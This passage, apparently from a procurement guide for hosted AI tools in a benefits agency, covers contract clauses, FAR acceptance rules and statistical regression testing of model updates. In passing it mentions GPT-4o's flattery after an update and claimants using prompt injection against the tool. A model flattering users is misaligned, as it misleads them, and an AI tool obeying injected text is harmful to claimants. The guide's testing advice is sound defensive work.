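> The supplier gives 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, system prompt, routing rules or reasoning settings, or lets the tool do more without approval. It may install a security fix or filter update immediately, but reports it within one working day. If it starts investigating a fault that may affect the agency's drafts, it tells the agency within one working day, even if it does not yet know the cause. An integrator passes on a model company's notice within one working day of receiving it. An early warning is not an admission of fault.

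This clause differs from GSA's mainly in that the notice period for faults starts when an investigation begins. Under this rule, the agency would have received notice of Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, after the fault's first three weeks but before the worst of it.

Suppliers will resist this, with some justification. They investigate many complaints that turn out to be unfounded, and a customer may panic at a warning that is withdrawn the next day. The last sentence of the clause is meant to make early warnings safer to send, but it may not be enough. A supplier's lawyers could still prefer that engineers call their work a "review" until they are sure.

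A right to refuse is only useful while the old version exists:

> During the 30 days, the agency can use both versions. If the new version fails the agency's tests, the agency may keep the old one for as long as the model company runs it. If a change already in use fails the tests, the supplier restores the previous version within two working days. If the supplier can't, the agency may suspend the tool, and the agency stops paying until the tool passes. After 30 days of suspension, the agency may end the contract without penalty.

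Restoring the model itself requires little more than suppliers of snapshots already offer, and the system prompt is also easy to restore. Shared filters and routing are much harder, because a model company normally runs one set for many customers and will not keep an old filter running for a single benefits office. In those cases the agency's main protection is the right to stop paying and leave. It should rely on the promise to restore mainly for the layers that the integrator controls.

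Two working days is a demanding but realistic limit for those layers, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o faster than that. If an integrator needs two weeks to restore an old system prompt, it probably didn't keep a copy.

### Who pays for retesting

A full retest of the benefits tool takes four caseworkers five days. If a caseworker's day costs the agency $400, each retest costs $8,000, plus any fees for running the model. Three unplanned retests a year would cost $24,000, or 6% of a $400,000 order. A supplier could accept a charge of that size, and it would still discourage casual changes.

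> Whoever makes a change pays for the testing it requires. The supplier credits the agency $8,000 for each full retest after a material change by the supplier or a company it depends on. The agency pays when it changes its own documents, benefit rates or types of claim. The price includes one planned upgrade a year. Each side pays its own costs after an urgent security fix.

A fixed credit avoids an argument over timesheets. Security fixes are exempt because a supplier that had to pay every customer $8,000 for closing a security hole might delay the fix until it could combine it with something else. The supplier could abuse the exception by calling ordinary updates urgent, so it should have to identify the weakness it fixed, in confidence if necessary.

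The hardest case is when the model company makes a change that the integrator can't control. Although the coalition would disagree, it is reasonable for the integrator to pay for the change and to charge a slightly higher price for the risk. The integrator chose the model, knew or could have known its retirement policy, and can spread the cost over many customers. An agency that bought a finished product can do none of that. If an agency's own developers call the model directly, the agency chose the model and will have to budget for its own retests.

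Making the supplier pay may also lead it to offer fewer updates, including good ones. The price therefore includes one planned upgrade each year, and the agency can buy a second if it wants one.

### Where a small buyer lacks the power to ask

GSA buys for the whole federal government but still had to accept "reasonable efforts" and a cap. The coalition's members account for a significant share of sales through GSA's contracts, but they report that model companies will not negotiate with them. A town council with a $30,000 subscription has no realistic chance of getting a model company to promise 30 days' notice of a routing change. Zava recommends copying GSA's structure for private contracts but warns buyers against assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

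The council is likely to get more from an integrator, which may be competing for the work. An integrator can agree to forward notices promptly, keep old system prompts, run the council's test cases and give credit for a retest, because none of these requires the model company's consent. Early in the negotiation, the council should probably drop its request for a right to refuse changes to shared filters, because it is unlikely to get that right and may lose a more useful term by asking for it.

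If the council can have only one term, the right to leave without penalty is probably the best choice. It covers any change, whatever the cause, and the council doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a promise. Monthly subscriptions often include something close to it already. A discounted three-year contract may take it away, and a 10% discount is poor compensation for being unable to leave a tool that has started getting deadlines wrong.

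Some protections need no negotiation. The council can pin a snapshot where the supplier offers one, save its drafts and check the model company's published retirement dates before signing. It can also keep 50 old cases with known answers and run them every month. Fifty cases will miss small changes, but they would reveal a collapse in accuracy like GPT-4's on questions about prime numbers. The council could share the work with neighbouring councils that use the same product. The supplier would also find it harder to refuse a clause if a dozen councils asked for it together.

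## Acceptance testing at delivery

Acceptance tests provide the baseline that a contract needs if it sets trigger scores and retest credits. The more immediate reason to run them is that the benefits agency gives up some of its rights over existing faults once it accepts the tool.

### What acceptance settles

A hosted model sold to the public will normally count as a commercial service under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US federal purchasing rules. The standard contract clause for such services is FAR 52.212-4. As published in *Part 52* (2025), it requires the supplier to offer for acceptance only what meets the contract, and it lets the agency test anything offered. If the service falls short, the agency can require the supplier to redo the work at no extra cost, or seek a lower price if redoing the work would not fix the problem.

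The agency keeps those rights after acceptance, but it has to use them within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. It also has to use them "before any substantial change occurs in the condition of the item", unless the defect caused the change.

The second limit makes sense for a truck, since a buyer who has rebuilt the engine can't fairly return the truck as faulty. With a hosted model, though, the supplier makes most of the changes. The agency might find in March that the tool has given wrong appeal deadlines since December. If the integrator replaced the model in February, it could argue that the item has substantially changed and the claim is too late. The agency could reply that a seller should not escape a claim by altering its own product. The agency has the better argument, but the clause does not specify who must have caused the change. One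 added sentence would settle this: "A change made by the supplier, or by a company it depends on, does not end the agency's rights over earlier defects."

Acceptance also limits what the agency can recover. Without an express warranty, the supplier does not owe consequential damages for defects in accepted items, which would probably rule out the cost of reopening wrongly refused claims. The supplier does warrant that the service is fit for the purpose described in the contract. The agency should describe that purpose as drafting decision letters with correct amounts and appeal deadlines, because the warranty would cover much less if the purpose were described as "AI writing assistance".

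*52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* is a stricter clause meant for supplies, so it is more likely to cover a specially built mine-hunting drone than the benefits tool. It makes acceptance final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or anything else the contract excepts. A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not find.

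The exception for latent defects suits a changing model poorly, because a fault introduced after acceptance can't be a latent defect in what the buyer accepted. A buyer who accepted GPT-4o in March 2025, for example, could not have used the exception to complain about the flattery that arrived in April. The navy might prove a latent defect if the drone's model has fixed weights and has always missed one rare shape of mine. But it would have to show that reasonable tests would not have found the fault, which would be harder if the testing had been thin.

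### The wording after the overhaul

The US government began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025. The new version of the commercial clause moves the acceptance paragraph from (a) to (b) and keeps the limit on substantial change. The surrounding guidance has changed more. The older *12.402 Acceptance* said the standard paragraph was generally suitable for "noncomplex" purchases, and told contracting officers to add other inspection procedures when a purchase was complex or its use critical. The law firm Schwabe's comparison of the old and new texts, *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), lists no section on acceptance in the new version.

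The advice was sound, and an agency can still follow it. The new clause ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict, with an addendum above the standard acceptance paragraph and the specification last. If an agency puts its test procedure and pass marks only in the specification, the standard paragraph could override them, so they belong in an addendum.

Under the revised rules, agencies must also rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing needed before it offers a commercial service for acceptance. This instruction doesn't cover later testing, which the clause still allows. Under *Part 46* (2025), the Department of Energy's text of the revised quality rules, no contract may prevent the government from inspecting. A busy contracting officer might still take the instruction as a reason to skip the agency's own tests.

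These rules are not yet permanent. According to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts, but the FAR Council did not propose the permanent version of the commercial rules until 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October. That round did not include Part 46. The agency's September 2025 contract could contain either version of the clause, so its staff should check the clause's date before relying on a paragraph letter.

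### Whether to accept every version

The benefits agency has to decide whether this version of the tool may draft letters and whether the supplier has earned this month's fee. A single acceptance in December would combine these decisions. The revised rules allow the agency to make both, since they define acceptance of services as approving them as "partial or complete performance" of the contract.

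The first decision needs the full set of tests, including scoring by caseworkers, and the agency should repeat these tests for each new model version. For the second, the weekly automatic test and a record of outages should be enough. A full acceptance every week would keep four caseworkers off claims permanently and give the supplier a new acceptance to rely on if a fault were found later.

An agency can also accept something without meaning to. According to the Department of Energy text, the law may treat a service as accepted if the buyer is slow to reject it. A variant of the commercial clause for work paid by the hour, which might cover developers hired to build the tool, presumes acceptance 60 days after delivery. If the supplier replaces the model in March and caseworkers keep using the tool, the supplier could claim by June that the agency had accepted the new version. The contract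 should state that using a version or paying an invoice does not count as accepting that version.

### Building the acceptance suite

Building the test suite starts with listing the errors the tool could make and the harm each would do. Federal rules already sort failures to meet a contract into three classes. A critical failure is likely to endanger people who depend on the service or to stop a vital part of the agency's work. A major failure is likely to make the service fail or become much less useful, and a minor one has little effect on its use.

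The benefits agency could class the refusal of a valid claim as critical, a small error in the amount as major, and clumsy phrasing as minor. It could also treat late deadlines as critical, because a date a week too late can make a claimant miss the appeal, whereas one a week too early may only hurry them. Under the revised rules, the office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the tests. In this agency, that should mean caseworkers and appeals staff, because they know which errors hurt people.

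The test cases should be drawn at random from a full year of the agency's own closed claims. A random draw brings in the crooked scans, missing pages and handwritten notes that a person choosing "typical" cases would leave out. Closed claims exclude those still under appeal, which probably include many of the hardest refusals. The agency can partly make up for this by adding recently decided appeals, but it should score them separately, because including them in the main score would make the tool look worse than it is on ordinary claims.

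The original decision may be wrong, so two experienced caseworkers should independently work out the correct decision, amount and deadline, and a third should settle any disagreement. This is the most expensive part of the testing, but without it the agency may mark the tool wrong for correcting an old mistake.

Bidders need to see the format of the files, so the agency could give them 50 cases that it will never use for scoring, and keep the rest private. It also has to remove names and claim numbers, which can make the test unrealistic. If staff retype the medical certificates to take out personal details, the tool gets clean text where a caseworker's file would contain a blurred scan. Covering the details on the image avoids this problem.

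The agency should run the suite with the same endpoint, accounts, region, filters and documents that caseworkers will use, and spread the cases over two weeks of working hours. A test that finishes in one evening could miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouting of August 2025, or catch it at its peak.

### How many cases a rare error needs

Each class of error needs its own limit, and the limit for a critical error determines how many cases the agency has to collect. Suppose the agency wants evidence that the tool gives a wrong deadline in fewer than 1% of refusal letters. If the true error rate were 1%, the tool would get n deadlines in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability first falls below 5% at 299 cases, where it is 0.0495.

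If a tool completes 299 independent test cases without an error, this supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because a tool that is wrong 1% of the time or more would do so less than one time in twenty. For any other target error rate p, the same confidence requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) error-free cases, rounded up, or roughly 3 ÷ p.

Requiring a perfect score rejects many good tools. A tool that is wrong once in 200 letters has half the error rate the agency allows, yet it would fail the 299-case test 78% of the time. Allowing one error fails fewer good tools but requires more cases. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of zero or one error in n cases is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at 473 cases. Each row below gives the same confidence that the error rate is under 1%.

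| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The row with one error allowed is a sensible choice for the benefits agency. A very good tool would usually pass, and a supplier who knows the table in advance will aim well below the limit.

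Only the refusals among the agency's 500 closed cases count for this purpose. If 100 of the cases were refusals, a perfect score on those would support a claim that the error rate is below about 3%. The agency would need 373 more refusals to reach 473. Software can check the deadlines in the drafts, so caseworkers would only have to confirm the correct dates.

The trigger for a material change, more than three wrong deadlines in 500 cases, is also too loose to use as the pass mark for acceptance. Three errors in 500 are evidence that the true error rate is below about 1.5%. That is enough to detect when an accepted tool has got worse, but an agency that wants evidence of a rate below 1% could allow only one error in 500.

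Testing for rarer errors soon requires an impractical number of cases. Evidence of a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error. At that point it is usually better to give the task to ordinary software. For example, software can calculate an appeal deadline from the decision date and insert it in the letter, so the tests only need to confirm that the letter shows the right date.

### What a pass covers

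The calculation treats the test cases as a random sample of the letters the tool will handle. If the sample included no carers' claims, the result is not evidence about them, however many cases were tested. Nor is it evidence about files longer than any in the suite, or about a version or filter that was not running during the test.

It also assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. If 60 of the refusals came from one clinic that uses one form, the tool will probably read them all correctly or all wrongly, so they count for much less than 60 cases. Running 100 cases three times produces 300 drafts but is still a test of 100 cases. The navy's problem is worse, because 299 successful passes over the same ten practice mines in the same bay show only that the drone can find those mines there.

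An error rate measured on honest claims can't be used to estimate the damage from deliberate attacks, because a claimant who finds a prompt injection that works can use it every time and share it with others. The agency needs separate tests in which people try to trick the tool.

Even with an error rate below 1%, an agency that sends 20,000 refusals a year could see nearly 200 drafts with a wrong deadline. Caseworkers should catch some of them, but the acceptance test can't show how many because it scores only the tool's drafts.

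### The baseline record

The test baseline is useful later only if the agency records it at delivery, because the agency has no copy of a hosted model to inspect afterward.

| What to save | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, model name returned, endpoint, region and time | Which version answered |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Whether a changed setting explains a different draft |
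| System prompt, tool definitions, guidance and rates table | Whether the integrator or the agency changed the inputs |
| Every raw output, including refusals and error messages | What the tool wrote, under any scoring rule |
| Cases, correct answers, scoring code and caseworkers' instructions | Whether a later test was the same test |
| Score for each case in each run | How much results vary when nothing has changed |

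Of the records from an acceptance test, the raw outputs are the ones agencies are most likely to discard and later regret losing. An agency that keeps them can rescore them if something such as the formatting marks around GPT-4's code turns out to have distorted the result. If it kept only the scores, it could not tell whether the model had become less capable or had only changed its formatting.

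An integrator may refuse to hand over its system prompt because it considers the prompt a trade secret. The agency can instead ask for a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character is altered. The hash does not reveal the prompt, but the agency can compare it with a later hash to check whether the prompt has changed. In a dispute, the integrator can show the prompt to an independent expert, who can confirm that it matches the hash.

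The record would also support a claim that a defect existed at acceptance. If the agency accepted the tool in December and makes the claim in March, it needs evidence of what the tool did in December, and by March the supplier may no longer run that version.

### How acceptance goes wrong

Public benchmarks are weak acceptance criteria, although they are free to the buyer and the supplier already has the scores. A high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence that a tool will copy a date correctly from a blurred certificate. The model may also have seen the questions in training, and the published score is usually for the model alone, without the integrator's prompt, filters and documents. Benchmarks can still help an agency decide which suppliers to invite.

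Similarly, a defence supplier's quality certificate is no reason to skip the tests. The US defence department's version of the quality rules, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, treats requirements for higher-level quality standards as additions to the standard inspection.

A supplier's demonstration can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Its engineers may run the demonstration on a development endpoint with longer reasoning, lighter filters and no other customers sharing the machines, so the agency accepts a different service from the one its caseworkers will use. To avoid this, agency staff, rather than the supplier, should submit the test cases from a caseworker's account and compare the model name in each response with the one in the contract.

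Agencies are probably most often tempted to set the pass mark after seeing the results. By then the agency has spent months on the purchase, and a score just below any sensible limit will look close enough. Even an adjustment that looks harmless weakens the evidence. Suppose the agency plans to test 299 cases and allow no errors, finds one error, and then adds 174 cases so that it can use the 473-case rule, which allows one. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would have had a 5% chance of passing whichever test the agency had chosen in advance, but it has about a 7.6% chance of passing when the agency combines them this way.

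Repeated attempts weaken the test even more. If a supplier can try the 299-case test three times, with fresh cases each time, a tool with a 1% error rate has about a 14% chance of passing at least once without having improved. Reusing the same cases would make a pass even weaker evidence, because the supplier could correct the tool for just the cases it had failed. Under the Department of Energy text, contracting officers are to discourage suppliers from repeatedly offering services that don't meet the contract. An agency could do that by allowing two attempts, requiring the supplier to explain what it changed between them, and using new cases for the second.

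The contract should also say who pays for retesting after a rejection. Under the supplies clause, the government can charge the contractor for a retest that an earlier rejection made necessary. The acceptance paragraph for commercial services does not expressly give this right, so the agency would have to add it.

All these numbers should be in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Bidders can then price the risk of failing, and agency staff will find it harder to lower the passing score later.

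Sometimes an agency will have good reasons to take a tool that has failed part of the test. This is called conditional acceptance in the revised rules, and the F-35 programme's provisional deliveries worked similarly. The supplier must correct the service by a set date. Before agreeing, the contracting officer needs advice from technical staff that the service is safe to use and will do its job. The agency should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of the correction, plus the related profit.

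That sum is hard to estimate for a hosted model, because an integrator often can't correct the model and may not know whether a new prompt will fix the fault. For services, the revised rules suggest avoiding this problem by valuing each task separately. If the agency priced award letters and refusal letters separately from the start, it would know how much to withhold when only the award letters passed.

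## Testing a new version against the old one

An acceptance test shows the agency whether one version of its tool is good enough. When the supplier offers a new model, the agency also needs to know which letters it gets wrong that the old one got right. An average score can't show this. If an update corrects 36 drafts and spoils 30 others, the score rises, even though 30 claimants would get a worse letter than before.

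A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. In ordinary software, a single failure usually means a programmer has introduced a bug. An update to a language model changes many answers at once, some for the better and some for the worse, so the agency has to decide how many new failures it can accept, and of which kinds.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old version passes and the new version fails. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined a rate for it while studying image-recognition models at Amazon:

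> negative flip rate = (cases the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

In one comparison, two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, were each right on 78.3% of the images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If each copy was right on half of the images where they differed, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of all the images and leave the overall score unchanged. Even replacing a much older and weaker network with this one caused new errors on about 3%.

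Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right. If 30 cases break out of 600, of which the old version passed 540, the rate is 5.0% when divided by all cases and 5.6% when divided by those the old version passed. If the old version had passed only half the cases, the second rate would be double the first, so a contract that sets a limit has to specify the formula.

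### How often language models break cases

An update to a language model can break many cases even when the score barely moves. *MUSCLE*, a study at Apple (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), compared small models before and after an update, with the same extra training for each task. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a test of choosing how a passage continues from 72.7% to 72.9%, but broke 10.3% of the cases. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy on the same test by eight percentage points and broke only 3.1%. A nearly unchanged score from the supplier is therefore not a reason for a buyer to test a minor update less thoroughly.

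In the study, about 49% of summaries scored worse between the two Llama versions. That figure counts any fall in a word-overlap score, however small, so it would be near 50% even if the two versions were equally good. An agency that has caseworkers score letters from 1 to 10 should decide in advance how large a drop counts as a flip.

Echterhoff and colleagues also counted cases in which both versions were wrong but gave different wrong answers. They argue that this matters because users learn to work around a model's usual mistakes. A caseworker who knows that the tool misreads handwritten dates will check those dates, but may miss the errors if a new version misreads typed dates instead. Their remedy is extra training that pulls the new model towards the old one wherever the new model's prediction is wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, but it requires access to the weights, so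 a customer of a hosted model can only ask the supplier to do it.

The best evidence on current commercial models is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three of their tests, yet between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, yet 6.7% of those questions improved. They chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so a set of easy benefit claims would probably show fewer changes in either direction.

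Formatting explained nearly all of that 3.9-point fall, which shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring software ignored surface details of layout. The agency should score its drafts both with and without those details, because a misplaced currency sign is a real failure if a payment system reads the amount directly from the draft, but only a nuisance if a caseworker reads it.

The cases that a new version gets wrong and the old one got right tend to be concentrated in certain groups. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label comments as toxic or harmless. Across all pairings of an older model with a newer one, 10.9% of individual answers regressed from right to wrong. In one of the two datasets, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the regressions. They recommend setting pass marks for meaningful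 groups of cases, because single answers change too often to serve as tests and an overall score is too coarse. For the benefits agency, the groups might be refusals, carers' claims and files with handwritten evidence.

Retesting only the cases that an update is likely to break would take less work, but nobody has found a reliable way to pick them, so the agency has to run all the cases. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of regressions involved cases on which the model had seemed very sure, giving the same answer every time they repeated the question. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on small open-weight models, such as the model's confidence and how far its probabilities had shifted. The best sign varied with the task and the update, and combining signs rarely helped. Most of these signs also require access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of hosted models don't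 provide.

### The paired comparison

The agency should run both versions on the same cases, with the same documents and settings, and compare the results case by case. It should alternate between the versions. Xu and Wu finished all their questions for one model before starting the next, so a fault in the service while one model was being tested could have looked like a difference between models.

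The comparison also has to happen while the old version still runs. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that, in open-source applications, developers made four in five moves away from a retired model only after it had stopped responding. If the contract includes a trial period, that is the natural time for the test.

Suppose the agency has added 100 harder cases to its acceptance suite, making 600. The old version passes 540 and the new one 546.

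| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 510 | 30 (b) | 540 |
| Old version fails | 36 (c) | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 546 | 54 | 600 |

The 534 cases on which the versions agree carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 66. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to fall in b as in c, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

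> (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 36)² ÷ 66 = 0.55

If the two versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. A value of 0.55 gives the agency no evidence that either version is better.

That is a weak reason to accept the new one. A test with very few cases will almost never find a difference, so a supplier could "pass" McNemar's test by keeping the test small. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The two sides agree beforehand on a margin, the largest loss the agency would tolerate, and the new version passes only if the data make a bigger loss unlikely. With n cases, the calculation is:

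> difference d = (c − b) ÷ n = 6 ÷ 600 = 1.0 point
>
> standard error = √[b + c − (c − b)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √65.94 ÷ 600 = 1.35 points
>
> lower bound = d − 1.645 × standard error = 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2 points

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from one random sample of cases to another. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so bounds calculated this way are too high only about one time in twenty. The new version may be better, and it is unlikely to be more than 1.2 points worse. It passes because the allowed margin is 2 points. Passing doesn't make the 30 flips harmless, since the new version also broke 5% of the cases.

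Pairing makes the test more precise without extra testing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and that shared difficulty cancels out in a paired difference. If the agency had compared only the two totals, as though each version had been tested on different claims, the lower bound would have been −1.8 points.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. One candidate, Amazon's Nova Lite, appeared 0.7 points better than the old model on Verint's own questions, but the uncertainty range extended to 4.75 points worse. Verint rejected it because the data didn't show an improvement. A buyer whose margin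 allowed a drop of up to 5 points would have kept Nova Lite as a candidate, while one with a 2-point margin would have rejected it.

The agency should therefore choose the margin based on how it would affect claimants. If the agency sends 50,000 letters a year, a margin of 2 points allows up to 1,000 more faulty drafts a year for caseworkers to catch. The agency has to set the margin, like the pass mark for acceptance, before seeing any results. Zhang and Yang (2026) calculated some margins from their data in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, and they caution that these margins rule out larger effects but don't show that two versions are equivalent.

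### Critical cases and the size of the test

Suppose 60 of the 600 cases are valid claims with untidy evidence, where the likely mistake is to refuse someone who is entitled to benefits. The agency classed that mistake as critical. The old version passes 59 of these cases. The new one passes 54, because it fails six that the old version passed (negative flips) and corrects the old version's one failure. The new version also passes 11 more of the other 540 cases than the old one does, so its overall score still rises.

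With so few differences, the agency should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Seven tosses have 128 equally likely outcomes, and eight of those outcomes contain at most one correction. Doubling that share to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the fall could be due to chance.

The new version may have gotten worse on the critical cases. Their score fell by more than eight points, but there are too few of them to rule out chance. If the true loss were that large, the agency would need about 140 critical cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. A caseworker can also read the six broken drafts in an hour or two. If four of them ignored a handwritten doctor's note, knowing that would be more useful to the agency than a more precise p-value.

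The full suite is smaller than it should be too. If the new version were exactly as good as the old one, and they disagreed on 11% of cases as here, a 600-case test with a 2-point margin would pass it only about 43% of the time. For an 80% chance, the agency needs:

> n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.11 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,700 cases

The 0.842 corresponds to the 80%. Miller gives a similar formula for detecting a difference in either direction, which uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and would require about 2,160 cases. Most of the cost would be the time caseworkers spend establishing the right answers. An agency that can't afford that could accept a 3-point margin, which needs about 760 cases, as long as it chooses that margin before the test.

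If the agency checks 20 groups for signs of damage, at least one will probably look bad by chance. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran 18 McNemar tests comparing neighbouring model versions. They used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 18, the next with 0.05 ÷ 17 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Only two of the 18 differences were significant after the correction. The agency needs a correction like this when it claims that an update has harmed a particular group and wants the supplier to pay, but not when a new version has to pass every group's non-inferiority test, because each added test only makes acceptance harder.

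### Repeated runs and related cases

The b and c in the table come from one run of each version, and a hosted model can pass a case one day and fail it the next without any update. Xu and Wu measured the effect of this by drawing one answer at random from each set of 50. Across their comparisons, 202 results had got reliably worse, but only 87 of them appeared as negative flips in the single answers. Another 88 negative flips were in cases that had not reliably got worse. If the benefits tool behaved similarly, about 15 of its 30 flips would be lasting, and the test would have missed about 20 other lasting flips.

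Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found much the same with small open-weight models and ten runs per question. Single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and a quarter of the changes they did show were noise. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%. Its results fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. The evidence of deterioration is weaker for his second pair of models, because shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as he observed.

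If the agency runs each case several times, it replaces the case's pass or fail with a pass rate. If the old version passes a case in all three runs and the new version passes it in two, the difference for that case is −0.33. The average of these differences is d, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error. McNemar's test no longer applies, because a case's result can now fall between pass and fail, but the non-inferiority test works as before.

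Extra runs soon bring less benefit, because they average out the model's randomness but not the luck of which claims are in the sample. In Miller's example, two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by half, and no number by more than two thirds. Cacioli estimates that three runs are enough to rank cases reliably, but they can't prove that any particular case has changed. Even three passes on the old version and three failures on the new one give p = 0.1. The agency could run everything three times and then rerun the critical flips ten more times on each version. It should use those reruns to diagnose the damage but leave them out of the overall score, because it chose the cases for their bad results.

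Related cases reduce the evidence in a way that repetition can't fix. Suppose the 600 cases are really 200 claimants with three letters each, and all three letters for a claimant pass or fail together. The difference is still 1.0 point, but the standard error grows by √3 to 2.3 points and the lower bound falls to −2.9. The new version now fails the 2-point test that it seemed to pass. Real groups are rarely so uniform. Miller gives a formula for the cases in between, which adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

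> clustered standard error = √[sum over groups of (sum within the group of (dᵢ − d))²] ÷ n

Here dᵢ is the difference for one case. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. The agency should record which claimant, clinic and form each case came from so it can make this correction.

### Graders that change

Someone has to judge whether a letter explains a refusal clearly. Many organisations give that job to a second language model, usually called a judge or grader, because human review is slow and expensive. Graders make errors, and these can cause a bad update to look acceptable.

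Verint compared its graders with human marking. On the company's own questions, the best grader passed about 90% of the answers that people had marked right and about 38% of those they had marked wrong. At those rates, a true drop of 5 points in quality would lower the grader's score by only 5 × (0.905 − 0.375), or about 2.7 points. A 2-point margin on the grader's scores would therefore tolerate a true loss of nearly 4 points. The 38% is a rough estimate from a small sample, which is why Casey and colleagues carried its uncertainty through to their final comparison. An agency that uses a grader should do the same, or at least set a tighter margin.

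Graders are also hosted models, so their suppliers update and retire them. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, contrary to the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. The new version of Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote specific commentary on each one, so someone reading a few of its reports might not have noticed the problem.

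The agency can avoid most of this by having one fixed version of the grader score both sets of drafts, mixed together and unlabeled. It should mix the drafts for human scorers too. If the grader has changed since the acceptance test, the new grader has to rescore the saved drafts from the old version of the tool. Otherwise, a difference between June's marks and December's could come from a change in either the tool or the grader.

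It also needs a way to check the new grader before trusting it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. An update to the tool can't affect those outputs, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. In Li's experiments this check detected a switch between two of Google's Gemini models in all 60 runs. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 gradings of such a set, followed by one of three responses:

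- If the grader gives most drafts the same score, or barely separates good drafts from bad, the agency shouldn't use it.
- If it puts the drafts in a different order, the agency has to score everything again with it or keep the old grader.
- If it is only uniformly stricter or more lenient, the agency can adjust the scores.

They settled the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the scheme is a sensible starting point that needs more testing.

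Taking a majority vote among several graders helps less than it seems to. Yang and colleagues asked one small model for one, three and five votes on each question, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. An unchanged grader can also become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) describes graders agreeing less with people when the mix of cases changes. When the agency extended its tool to carers' claims, its caseworkers should have scored some of those letters by hand and compared their scores with the grader's.

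### Retuning the prompt

The agency's developers wrote the tool's prompt by testing it on the old model, so a comparison that reuses the prompt may be unfair to the new model. In the toxicity study, Ma and colleagues tried four prompts on every model. A detailed instruction was best or nearly best until the last update, when a short instruction with two examples beat it by 8.7 points.

The benefit of retuning is less clear. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on ten others and found that they mostly made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy, with an average drop of 1.4%. Verint's old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on its new models. A prompt from an automatic tuning tool scored 8 points higher on the company's own questions, but it did no better on a public test set and made the model decline to answer more often. Another tool's prompt scored about 3 points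 lower on the public set. Tuning can easily fit a prompt to the quirks of the test.

The agency has to fit any retuning into the trial period. The data company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first migration, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It later cut this to a couple of weeks by running a small set of tasks on the new model, rewriting only the prompts that failed, and repeating until they passed. It then ran a separate regression test on its current work.

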